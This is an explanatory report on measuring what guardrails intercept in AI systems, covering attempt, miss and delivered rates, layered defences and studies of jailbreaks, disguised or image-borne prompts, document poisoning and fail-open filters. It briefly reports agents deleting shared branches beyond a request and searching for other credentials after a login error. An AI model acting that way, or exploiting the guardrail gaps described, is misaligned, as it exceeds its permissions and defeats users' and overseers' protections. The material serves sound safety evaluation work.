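# Reporting what guardrails intercepted when evaluating AI systems

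## What is a wrapped AI system, and what can its guardrails intercept?

A wrapped AI system is an AI model together with the guardrails around it. The model is the trained network that writes text and, in many newer products, operates software for the user. A guardrail is a component outside the model that can block, replace, reroute or flag a request, an output or an action. People who use a chatbot or coding assistant are usually using the wrapped system. One filter may check their message before the model receives it, another may check the answer before it reaches them, and another may check the model's actions before they affect any files, accounts or payments.

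Guardrails complicate safety evaluations. In these tests, developers and outside testers give a system dangerous requests or put it in situations that invite misbehavior, then count the harmful results. If a test finds none, someone who sees only the system's output can't tell whether the model declined every dangerous request or complied with half of them and a filter blocked the answers.

Developers usually publish their findings in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. They can revise the card after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on three later days that month, once to correct figures from a misconfigured evaluation.

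### The path of one request

An AI agent is a model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. A user might ask an agent to write a program that copies the saved passwords from a colleague's laptop, and then to install the program on that laptop.

An input filter may stop this request before the model receives it. Such a filter is typically a classifier, a smaller AI model trained to sort text into allowed and disallowed. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the sample response to a cybersecurity block has empty content and zero output tokens. Because the model made no attempt, the log holds no evidence of whether it would have declined or written the program. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a defended system as having two components that can refuse, the guardrail and the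 model, and when the guardrail blocks first, the model never receives the question.

The input includes more than the user's message. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so the password instruction could be in a document that the user merely opened. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, an input guardrail starts alongside the model by default to save time. The kit's documentation, *Guardrails*, warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail fires. An evaluator can be sure that the model made no attempt on a blocked request only if the guardrail finishes before the model starts.

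If the filter lets the request through, the model itself may still refuse it, for example by replying "I can't help you collect someone else's passwords." Developers train this behaviour into the model, and it stays with the model wherever it runs. Developers can also make refusals adjustable. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk.

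Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* uses "refusal" for a classifier cutting off an answer, an error from an input check, and the model itself declining. The first carries the machine-readable label "refusal", while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. A tester who counted the labels would therefore count the guardrail's blocks and miss the model's refusals.

If the model writes the password program, it has made an attempt. An attempt is an unsafe output or action that the model produces, whether or not anything stops it. The term does not imply intent, since a model can make an attempt by misreading an instruction or by following a malicious one.

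An output filter can stop a model's answer, such as a program, before it reaches the user. This is an interception, which means that a guardrail blocks an attempt before it takes effect. Blocking the answer rather than the request leaves an output to examine, if someone keeps the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), describes an older design that pairs an input classifier with a second classifier that checks only the answer as it appears. It proposes replacing this design with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in the context of the question. This helps when an attacker asks for an answer in disguised wording, because the answer may look harmless alone but plainly harmful when read with the request.

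Some filters monitor the model's internal activity. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the numerical patterns inside the model as it generates text. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. A pause is not an interception if the answer resumes, so counting every alarm would overstate the number of interceptions.

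Interception can also be partial. Many products send an answer to the user piece by piece, and a guardrail may block it midway. Anthropic tells programmers to discard whatever arrived before the block, but by then the text has left the company's system, and the user in the example could already have the first forty lines of the program.

The request also called for installing the program on the laptop. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, change a file or send a payment. The surrounding software carries out these calls, but a permission check comes first. Sometimes a person does the checking. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains a set-up in which the model can still call for an action, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it. In other systems, a classifier does the checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto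 mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The classifier uses only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's own commentary so that a persuasive excuse cannot influence the decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced this check as the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

The actions a permission check stops need not look sinister. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Both agents attempted actions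 that the check should intercept.

A guardrail can block an action without changing how often a model attempts it. *APort Vault* (2026) gave models the same prompts with and without an authorization check on money transfers. The models requested transfers at the same rate in both conditions, and the check changed only whether the transfers were executed. The check applied the researchers' written policy and did not assess harm, so transfers went through where the policy allowed any recipient.

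A denied action does not always end the task. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path, and the agent carries on. The system stops and turns to the human only after three denials in a row or twenty in one session. One user request can therefore produce several intercepted attempts and still finish with a harmless result.

With rerouting, the user still gets a reply, but from a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer guardrails), it added classifiers that hand requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects to a less capable model. That weaker model would then reply to the password request, and might refuse it or answer with less skill. If the classifier fires at once, the stronger model makes no attempt. If it fires midway, the stronger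 model has already written part of an answer, and Anthropic explains that on a streaming connection the weaker model continues from that part. For about an hour afterwards, the system may also send later messages in the conversation straight to the weaker model. Those turns contain no block, because no model declined them, so the log would record one interception followed by turns in which the stronger model never ran.

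Because of such details, testers need to state their configuration, which is the exact combination of model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and active guardrails they used. For its own cybersecurity tests of Fable 5, Anthropic set the system to block outright instead of giving the weaker model's answer, which was the default for users of its apps.

The last guardrail is a monitor that flags things afterwards. OpenAI runs one alongside GPT-6 Astra that checks the agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that it has strayed from the user's instructions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it works in parallel with the agent, and OpenAI warns that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes". For some kinds of connection, it can only send an alert. If the password program is already running on the colleague's laptop when the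 alert arrives, the program counts as a delivered output, meaning something unsafe that got through. The alert may still lead OpenAI to suspend the account, which could prevent another theft, but the monitor did not intercept this one. Engineers sometimes deliberately run a blocking guardrail in a similarly passive way, called shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked without blocking anything.

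A guardrail's alarm doesn't prove that it caught something harmful. When a guardrail blocks something harmless, the block is a false positive, and some developers accept many of them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because the company preferred an overly broad filter to a later release. Even a request for help reading a lab result could trigger the filter. A count of blocks therefore mixes blocked requests, intercepted attempts and mistakes, and someone has to sort them before the count can be used to learn much about the model.

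### Helpful-only model, bare model, wrapped system

Testers can run the same model in three conditions, which answer different questions.

| Configuration | Does the model refuse? | External guardrails | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | No | None | What is the model able to do? |
| Bare model | Yes, as trained | None | How does the model behave by itself? |
| Wrapped system | Yes, as trained | Active | What reaches the user or the outside world? |

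A helpful-only model is one that its developer has trained or altered to refuse nothing. Users do not normally get it. It exists because refusals hide ability. A model that declines a question about viruses scores the same as one that does not know the answer. The bare model is the released model, with its own safety training, run without external guardrails. In the password example, the helpful-only model would write the program if it could, the bare model might refuse, and the wrapped system might stop the program even if the model wrote it.

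The GPT-6 Astra card includes all three versions. OpenAI used a helpful-only version to measure some biological skills that it had trained the released model to withhold. It ran its everyday safety benchmarks and jailbreak tests on the bare model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with the safeguards on to see whether it refused harmful requests and allowed harmless ones. That test counted both full blocks and evasive answers from the model as refusals, so its score describes the wrapped system as a whole and doesn't show which part refused.

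### Why "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" are ambiguous

Many evaluations call a model "pre-mitigation" if it lacks safety measures and "post-mitigation" if it has them. These terms are ambiguous because safety training and external filters are both mitigations, and a developer can apply either without the other.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. It defines the pre-mitigation model as a research version without the additional safety training, and the post-mitigation model as the launched version with that training. These definitions leave out external guardrails, although the card describes some, including a blocklist to protect personal data and a rule against visiting arbitrary web addresses. A reader cannot tell from the definitions alone whether a "post-mitigation" score belongs to the bare model or to the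 wrapped system.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define the terms more broadly. They call a model post-mitigation if it has undergone any of safety training, other fine-tuning, or input and output filtering. Their pre-mitigation model is a helpful-only model, which refuses nothing. They add that "pre" can also be misleading about timing, since developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together. An earlier, unmitigated version may never have existed, and the developer would then have to build one for the test.

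The bare model is post-mitigation if "mitigation" means safety training, but pre-mitigation if it means filters. Plainer wording does not always help. Bowen and colleagues point to cybersecurity tests that Meta described as run "without guardrails", in which the models still refused requests. Refusals would be puzzling from a helpful-only model but are expected from a bare one.

Evaluators disagree about which of these configurations a safety result should describe. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results both before and after mitigation, because either alone can give a misleading picture of safety. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in company settings, scores a vendor's block as part of the result because anyone who deploys the model gets that behaviour. It reports the scores without the blocked runs in a separate table.

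## How can a filtered result mislead about risk?

Testing a model wrapped in guardrails often produces a single figure, the delivered rate (d), which is the share of test cases in which something unsafe gets through. It depends on the attempt rate (a), the share of test cases in which the model attempts something unsafe, and the miss rate (m), the share of those attempts that the guardrails fail to stop.

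Suppose a tester runs N cases, the model makes an attempt in K of them, and J of those attempts get past the guardrails. Then a = K/N and m = J/K. Multiplying the two cancels K and leaves J/N, which is the delivered rate:

d = a × m

If a model attempts unsafe output in 50 of 1,000 cases and the guardrails miss 5 of those attempts, the attempt rate is 5%, the miss rate is 10%, and the delivered rate is 0.5%. A second model that makes 500 attempts in 1,000 cases, behind guardrails that miss 1% of them, also has a delivered rate of 0.5%. Users of the two systems would see unsafe output equally often, although the second model attempts it ten times as often.

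An input filter can make the attempt rate lower in the wrapped system than in the bare model, because a blocked request never reaches the model and so adds to N but not to K. The examples below assume a single output filter, which leaves the two rates equal.

### Two systems with the same clean result

Suppose systems A and B each go through 1,000 test cases and deliver nothing unsafe. Their true rates of unsafe delivered outputs could still be above zero, and the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of N clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the p at which that chance falls to 5%. This is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 1,000 cases, the bound is about 0.3%.

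The rule is familiar from drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to medical researchers and tells them to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before interpreting a zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to AI safety tests. Zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the true rate of harmful outputs.

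A system can also pass a test by luck. One that delivers something unsafe in 1 of every 1,000 cases on average has about a 37% chance of delivering nothing unsafe in a 1,000-case test. By Kaur's calculation, a tester would need about 3,000 cases to bring that chance below 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but test writers often produce many variations of one template. With 25 prompts per template and even a weak correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction reduces 1,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 294 independent ones. This raises the upper bound from 0.3% to about 1%. The examples here use the uncorrected figure.

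Now suppose the testers also publish the attempts. The model made none in system A and 200 in system B, where the guardrail caught them all. B's attempt rate is therefore 20%, give or take about 2.5 points. The rule of three applies here too, so zero misses in 200 attempts puts the guardrail's miss rate, m, at no more than 3/200, or 1.5%.

This extra information does not change the bound on today's delivered rate. For B, the bound is 20% × 1.5%, or 0.3%, as before. For A, the attempt rate is at most 0.3%, and the test contains no evidence about the guardrail, which might miss every attempt, so the bound is 0.3% × 100%, or 0.3% again. A customer who will use exactly the tested configuration for the same kinds of requests learns nothing more about delivered harm from seeing the attempts.

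The attempts matter when the conditions change:

| Condition | Delivered rate, system A | Delivered rate, system B |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail as tested | At most 0.3% | At most 0.3% |
| Guardrail off | At most 0.3% | About 20% |
| Guardrail misses 10% of attempts | At most 0.03% | About 2% |

If the guardrail is off, every attempt gets through, so d equals a. If it misses one attempt in ten, d is a tenth of a. Someone who had seen only the two clean results would have no reason to expect the systems to differ in either case.

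System A may not remain the safer choice if the models or the ways people misuse them change. Suppose a model update or a new kind of misuse causes both models to make an attempt in every case. B's guardrail caught 200 attempts in the test, and if it handles the new ones as well as the old ones, B's delivered rate stays at or below 1.5%. A's guardrail was never tested because A's model made no attempts, so A's delivered rate could be anywhere up to 100%.

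The table is based on the assumption that the model makes attempts at the same rate whether the guardrail is on or off. That was true of the money transfers in *APort Vault*. But an agent that responds to each denial by looking for another way to finish the job may make more attempts with the guardrail on.

Counting attempts also yields more data from a limited test. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on the scoring rule, and that a rule which counts more kinds of events can make an otherwise too rare category measurable in a test of feasible size. Counting attempts instead of delivered outputs has the same effect. System B's tester has 200 events to study instead of zero, although those events are evidence about the model and the guardrail separately and do not directly measure delivered harm.

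### What can change after the test

An outage is the simplest way to lose a guardrail, and engineers have to decide whether a system should stop or continue when its filter fails. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a service that screens requests to Google's models and the models' answers. If the service is unreachable, returns an error or does not operate in the region, the platform skips the screening and processes the request anyway. Microsoft's Azure cloud service also completes a request if its content filter is down or too slow, and the response then includes an error message that a programmer can check for.

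Even short outages matter when the attempt rate is high. If system B's filter were down 1% of the time, the outages alone would add 0.2 percentage points to its average delivered rate (1% of 20%), two-thirds of the bound from the original test. For system A, they would add at most 0.003 points.

Developers also retune their guardrails, so a miss rate measured before a change may not apply to the current filter. When Anthropic revised Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, the number of biology questions handed to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 with safeguards that produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Both changes were meant to let more harmless requests through, and neither shows that the filters now miss more harmful ones.

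Someone other than the company that deploys a system may retune its filter. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record a change on March 26, 2026 that improved the accuracy of the filters for malicious links and harmful content and reduced false positives. A customer who tested a product in February would have had a different configuration in April without changing anything, though in this case the change probably helped.

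The same model may also be available by a route with fewer guardrails. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off its content filters, or have them label harmful content without blocking it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did far better than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks such as exploit development. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the tasks and passed them to that older model. These tests measure ability, so they do not give an attempt rate, but anyone who saw only Fable 5's scores would badly underestimate the underlying model.

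A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters and monitors. If system B's weights were stolen, its delivered rate on the tested requests would be at least 20%, the rate at which the bare model attempts them. System A's low attempt rate is only slightly reassuring, because a thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing. In that case, the helpful-only model is a better guide to the danger.

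Some material never gets a proper check even when the filter is working. Google's integration does not screen documents or file uploads such as PDFs, so programmers have to call the screening service separately for those. Microsoft's filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. If a tenth of system B's outputs were in a format its filter could not read, the delivered rate would be about 2%, as in the last row of the table.

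An attacker who adapts is harder to put into the formula because both factors can change at once. The attacker looks for requests that the model will answer and the guardrail will miss, and discards the rest, so the guardrail ends up receiving the attempts it handles worst.

### A miss rate from someone else's test set

Many developers buy or download a guardrail that another organisation has already tested. Multiplying its published miss rate by the attempt rate of their own model gives the wrong delivered rate if the model's attempts differ from those in the published test.

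A model might make 200 attempts in 1,000 requests. Suppose 180 are crude, such as an answer full of obvious threats, and the guardrail misses 1% of them. The other 20 are subtle, such as dangerous advice in the ordinary language of a profession, and the guardrail misses half. On average, it misses 1.8 crude attempts and 10 subtle ones, so the true miss rate is 11.8/200, or 5.9%, and about 12 unsafe outputs per 1,000 requests get through. Someone who estimated m from a benchmark of only crude cases would get 1% and predict 2 unsafe outputs per 1,000 requests.

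Subtle attempts are a tenth of the total but account for 85% of the misses, so a tester who samples few of them will be very unsure of their miss rate, the figure that matters most. Suppose 20 of the 200 attempts in system B were subtle and the guardrail caught them all. The rule of three is too rough for so few attempts, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 14% on the miss rate for subtle attempts, against 1.5% for the whole set. If B's users moved on to requests that led only to subtle attempts, and attempts were as frequent overall as before, the delivered rate could be as high as 2.8%.

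Real guardrails show gaps at least as large as the one in the example. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score of the guard models on prompts from published collections, classifying 91.0% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% on 145 new prompts that the researchers wrote. The study suggests that the model may have overfitted to public benchmarks, whose prompts tend to request harm explicitly. The new set is small, but sampling error cannot explain a drop of 57 points.

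A guardrail's verdict can also depend on the text that accompanies a request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) looked at products that fetch documents and give them to the model with the user's question. Across the five guardrails studied, adding even one harmless, irrelevant document changed some verdicts. A miss rate measured on questions alone may not hold for a product that searches the web before it answers.

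Kaur shows mathematically that a clean result on one set of prompts places no upper limit on harm in use unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the two. All the harm might come from a kind of request that users make often but the test barely covered. To examine that link in practice, Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still be close to what real attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

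A record of the model's own intercepted attempts avoids part of this problem. It shows what this model sent to the guardrail in this product, so the tester can measure m on the right material, or at least see how much a borrowed benchmark differs from it.

### Why the block rates of several layers cannot simply be multiplied

Many systems have several guardrails in a row, so that one may catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attempts and fail independently, only 1% of attempts get past both. If they fail on exactly the same attempts, the second filter adds nothing and 10% get through.

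Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that check the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of inputs that get past each layer, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. The first term is the product of their miss rates, and the second adjusts it for that correlation. For two filters that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 5.5%.

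Two filters can have correlated failures even if they share no code, training data or method. Suppose a second filter is added for the earlier model that made 180 crude attempts and 20 subtle ones. Both filters miss 1% of crude attempts and 50% of subtle ones, and they err independently within each group. Each filter has an overall miss rate of 5.9%, so multiplying the two rates predicts a combined miss rate of 0.35%. But about 5 of the subtle attempts and almost none of the crude ones get past both filters, so the combined miss rate is actually 2.5%, about seven times the prediction. The failures are correlated only because the subtle attempts are harder for both filters to catch.

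Alotaibi and Ahmed tested working defences for such dependence. They put seven defences around two openly downloadable models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and ran automated attacks that adapted to each defence, using 100 harmful requests. They ran the whole procedure three times, so each defence faced 300 attacks per model. An AI grader judged whether the final answers were harmful. Vicuna was the main target because its safety training is weak, and researchers can only tell whether two defences fail together if both sometimes fail.

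Attack success in this experiment is a delivered rate, the share of attacks that ended in a harmful answer. The results for Vicuna were:

| Defence | How it works | First attack type | Second attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate model classifies requests and answers | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Sends several altered copies of the request and takes a majority vote | 65% | 19% |
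| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's internal activity midway through the network | 73% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for unusual surface patterns in the text | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads internal activity near the start of the network | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |

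The guard model cut the success rate of the first type of attack from 74% to 3%. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the other five defences made no measurable difference. The second type of attack did worse than the first in almost every case, possibly because it had only about a thirtieth of the search budget. But it did better against the guard model, succeeding 19% of the time, close to its 22% with no defence. A developer who had tested only the first type of attack would have chosen the guard model and expected a miss rate that was far too low.

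At the same setting, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt from one simple attack and none from the main one, so its miss rate depended on which attack was used.

A high block rate does not always mean much protection. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed how many succeeded. Most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway because the model would not have given a harmful answer. A log of 514 blocks would look like 514 harmful answers prevented unless someone also worked out whether the guardrail or the model was responsible for each safe outcome.

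To find out whether the defences failed together, Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no defence. The sets of requests that succeeded had a correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of defences exceeded that level by more than 0.026, well within the noise. With the guard model excluded, adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model removed 71% of the correlation between the defences on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2. So the defences did tend to fail on the same requests, and on Vicuna this was mainly because some requests succeeded more easily than others, as in the crude-and-subtle example.

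The researchers then attacked the defences as a combined stack. Leaving out the guard model, which was strong enough to mask the effect of the others, multiplying the six separate attack success rates gives about 14%. That is a poor estimate because the defences' failures are correlated, and because each rate already includes the requests that the model itself refused, so the product counts those refusals six times. The researchers used a more careful estimate, the share of requests on which the attack had beaten all six defences separately, which was 47%. The combined stack let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best single defence of the six. Stacking therefore helped, but by less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

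The estimate was also too low for all four pairs of defences that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled, and for the six-layer stack on Llama-2, which let through 6.3% of attacks against an estimate of 1.3%. They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, which separate tests cannot show. For example, some defences alter the request or the model's instructions, which changes the input to later defences. With the guard model included, the stack on Vicuna let through 2.3%, which cannot be distinguished from the guard model's own 3%. The full stack on Llama-2 stopped all 300 attacks. The researchers report this as no successful attack within their search budget, not as a zero rate. The rule of three would not be safe here either, because the 300 attacks were three runs over the same 100 requests.

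The interactions also affected harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8% of them. The separate tests implied that the seven-layer stack would reject 60%, but it rejected 83%, including many that no single defence had stopped.

These experiments used two small, old models, one set of harmful requests and single-turn conversations, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The relation between the layers' failures is a mathematical identity and holds for any pair of guardrails that check the same input, but measuring the size of the correlation requires testing the particular stack against a stated attacker.

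The AI grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, apparently because the material was too harmful for it to discuss. Software that expects a score could easily record these cases as "no harm found". That would have lowered the measured attack success by 7 to 9 points for most of the defences, and from 74% to 66% for Vicuna with no defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead sent the 240 answers to a second grader from a different developer, which judged 167 of them harmful. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers without seeing the graders' verdicts. These were 341 on which the first grader's repeated judgments had disagreed, 197 it had declined to judge, and 80 drawn at random from those on which its judgments had all agreed. The researcher judged 494 of the 618 harmful, compared with 402 for the graders.

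## Who stopped the unsafe output, the guardrail or the model?

Published tests of guardrails usually report how many harmful requests the guardrail and the model stopped together, but not how many each stopped. Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately and found that the same guardrail accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the total, depending on what text it received.

### Counting blocks and refusals separately

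The guardrails in this comparison are input filters that return a fixed message when they block a request and otherwise pass it to the model unchanged. A response therefore can't be both a guardrail block and a model refusal, and anyone who has the stored responses can count each kind without running the model again.

The researchers counted a response as a block only if it matched the fixed message exactly. A looser match would have included some of the model's own refusals. An AI grader then decided which of the remaining responses were refusals. When it graded the same responses again, the result changed by no more than one percentage point. The guardrail's share is:

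share = blocks / (blocks + refusals)

The main comparison put WildGuard, a text-only classifier, in front of two downloadable models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each condition used 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

In the most realistic text condition, the attacker disguised each request as another kind of writing, and WildGuard read the disguised version, as it would in a real product. It blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 requests, and the models refused another 34 to 44. WildGuard therefore accounted for 41–45% of the requests that were stopped.

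The share fell to zero when the request reached the model in an image. WildGuard received only a placeholder sentence and let all 100 requests through, so every refusal came from the model. When the researchers sent undisguised requests as text, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful ones, 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones, and 78 of 100 harmless ones chosen because they look alarming. When they sent the same three sets as images, it blocked none of them because it never received their content.

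The 99% share came from a condition that could not occur in a real product. The researchers gave WildGuard the original, undisguised benchmark requests, while the model would still have received the disguised versions. WildGuard blocked 98 of the 100 requests, and the models refused about one of the other two. The delivered rate was 1%, compared with 25–48% when WildGuard read the disguised text. Someone who saw only the delivered rates could easily think the guardrail had become better at detecting harm.

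Test software can create this condition by accident. A benchmark may store both the original request and the disguised one, and a program may pass the wrong one to the guardrail. The researchers read the code of four other test programs and of a widely used benchmark for attacks through images. The benchmark stores the two texts side by side, with nothing to show which is which. They found no results inflated by this mistake outside their own experiments.

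Zhang and colleagues thought of the analysis after collecting the first data, so they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new conditions, where both held. When they repeated the text conditions, the counts were almost the same. The exact percentages apply to one guardrail, two small models and two kinds of disguise, but the method works for any guardrail that replaces the response with a recognisable message.

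Reporting what each guardrail blocked can also distinguish guardrails that have similar overall refusal rates. One comparison tested guardrails on InternVL3 with 100 undisguised harmful requests sent as images. With GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images, the system refused all 100 requests, and the guardrail itself blocked 99 of them. With Llama Guard 3, which reads only text, the system refused 91, and the guardrail blocked none of them. A company that chose Llama Guard 3 because of the 91 refusals would have been relying entirely on InternVL3 to refuse, and would have lost that protection if it later switched to a more compliant model.

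### A benefit that shrank from 63 points to 3

The text a defence receives can also distort results when the defence rewrites answers instead of blocking requests. One such defence, ECSO, runs only when a message includes an image. It prompts the model to check whether its first answer is harmful. If the model labels it harmful, ECSO prompts the model to describe the image, then to write a new answer from that description and the user's question, without the image.

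Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated picture to disguised text requests, which switched ECSO on. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and one kind of disguise, the delivered rate was 68% without the picture and 5% with it, an apparent benefit of 63 points. But the test software had put the original, undisguised request into ECSO's follow-up questions. When ECSO read only what the attacker had sent, the benefit was 3 points, which could easily have been chance. In a later run it was 11 points, still not statistically significant.

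To find the source of the inflated benefit, the researchers gave the original request to one step of ECSO at a time, using InternVL3 and Pixtral. They had predicted that the request would matter most in the step that judges whether the first answer is harmful, but it made no measurable difference there. Giving it to the step that writes the replacement answer cut the delivered rate by 18 points on one model and 26 on the other for the same kind of disguise. The rate fell because the model was answering a plain harmful request instead of a disguised one, not because ECSO had become better at detecting the attack.

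Some defences gave about the same results whether or not the software gave them the original request. SemanticSmooth, which rewords a request several times and takes a majority vote over the answers, cut InternVL3's delivered rate from 57% to 2% or 3% in both cases. It answers reworded versions of what the attacker sent, and the original request affects only which answer it chooses.

### Why testers also need a run without the guardrail

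The guardrail's share of refusals shows whether the guardrail or the model refused requests, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. To measure that, testers also have to give the same requests to the same model with the guardrail off.

Zhang and colleagues did this with undisguised requests on three models. The table gives the number of harmful answers per 100 requests:

| Model | Text, no guardrail | Text, WildGuard | Images, no guardrail | Images, WildGuard | Images, GuardReasoner-VL |
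|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 45 | 0 | 60 | 59 | 2 |

WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests for every model, but it prevented only 3 harmful answers from Qwen3-VL and 45 from Pixtral. InternVL3 refused 96 of the 100 requests without a guardrail, so most of WildGuard's blocks made no difference for that model.

The image results show that testing a guardrail only on cautious models can hide its failures. WildGuard, which cannot read images, blocked none of these requests, yet few harmful answers were delivered on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, the two cautious models. On Pixtral, the delivered rate was 59% with WildGuard, almost the same as with no guardrail, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

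In their 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported results with and without Anthropic's earlier pair of input and output classifiers. With the classifiers on, the system stopped more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts held out for testing. Without them, the model refused 14%. The classifiers therefore added at least 81 percentage points, which a reader could not have worked out from the 95% alone.

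These two figures put the classifiers' share between about 85% and 100%. It was about 85% (81 of 95) if the classifiers blocked only attempts that the model would have answered, and 100% if they also blocked everything that the model would have refused. The benefit is the same in both cases, so a developer deciding whether to keep the classifiers should look at the difference between the runs. The share is more useful for checking whether a guardrail is working at all, as with WildGuard and the images.

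Neither count guarantees that a refusal was safe. In one of the disguised-text conditions on InternVL3, the 100 responses divided as follows:

| Outcome | Responses |
|---|---|
| Guardrail blocked the request | 28 |
| Model refused and gave nothing harmful | 21 |
| Model refused but also gave harmful content | 13 |
| Model gave harmful content without refusing | 35 |
| Neither a refusal nor harmful | 3 |

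The formula counts 34 refusals here and gives WildGuard a share of 45%. But 13 of those refusals also contained harmful content. Including them, the rate of harmful content delivered was 48%, whereas subtracting the blocks and refusals from 100 would have given an estimate of at most 38%. Across all the guardrail conditions, 259 of 5,000 responses were both refusals and harmful.

### Comparing answers to the same question

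Even two matched runs can mislead if testers compare only their totals. A defence may fix some answers and spoil others, and the totals will show only the net change.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, studied this in systems that look up documents before answering. The attacker plants false passages in the document collection to make the system give a chosen wrong answer. For each question, the researchers saved four answers, one for each combination of clean or poisoned documents, with or without a defence. The net reduction in the attacker's answers is P − J, where P is the share of poisoned questions on which the defence removed the attacker's answer and J is the share on which it introduced that answer.

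One of the defences, TrustRAG, filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts between sources. On 100 questions from the HotpotQA collection, with one planted passage each, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so the number of responses containing that answer stayed at 60. Counting only the 20 removals would suggest a benefit that the total did not show.

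However, the researchers' automatic count included any response that contained the attacker's answer, even if the response went on to reject it. When they read the 40 changed pairs by hand, they confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended response mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. So TrustRAG helped, removing about 10 more false answers than it introduced on those pairs, although the automatic count had suggested that it made no difference overall.

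This experiment was about wrong answers, not refusals, but the comparison is just as useful for guardrails that alter a request, an instruction or a document. These guardrails can cause new failures by changing what the model reads. A guardrail that only blocks cannot do this, because its fixed message contains nothing harmful.

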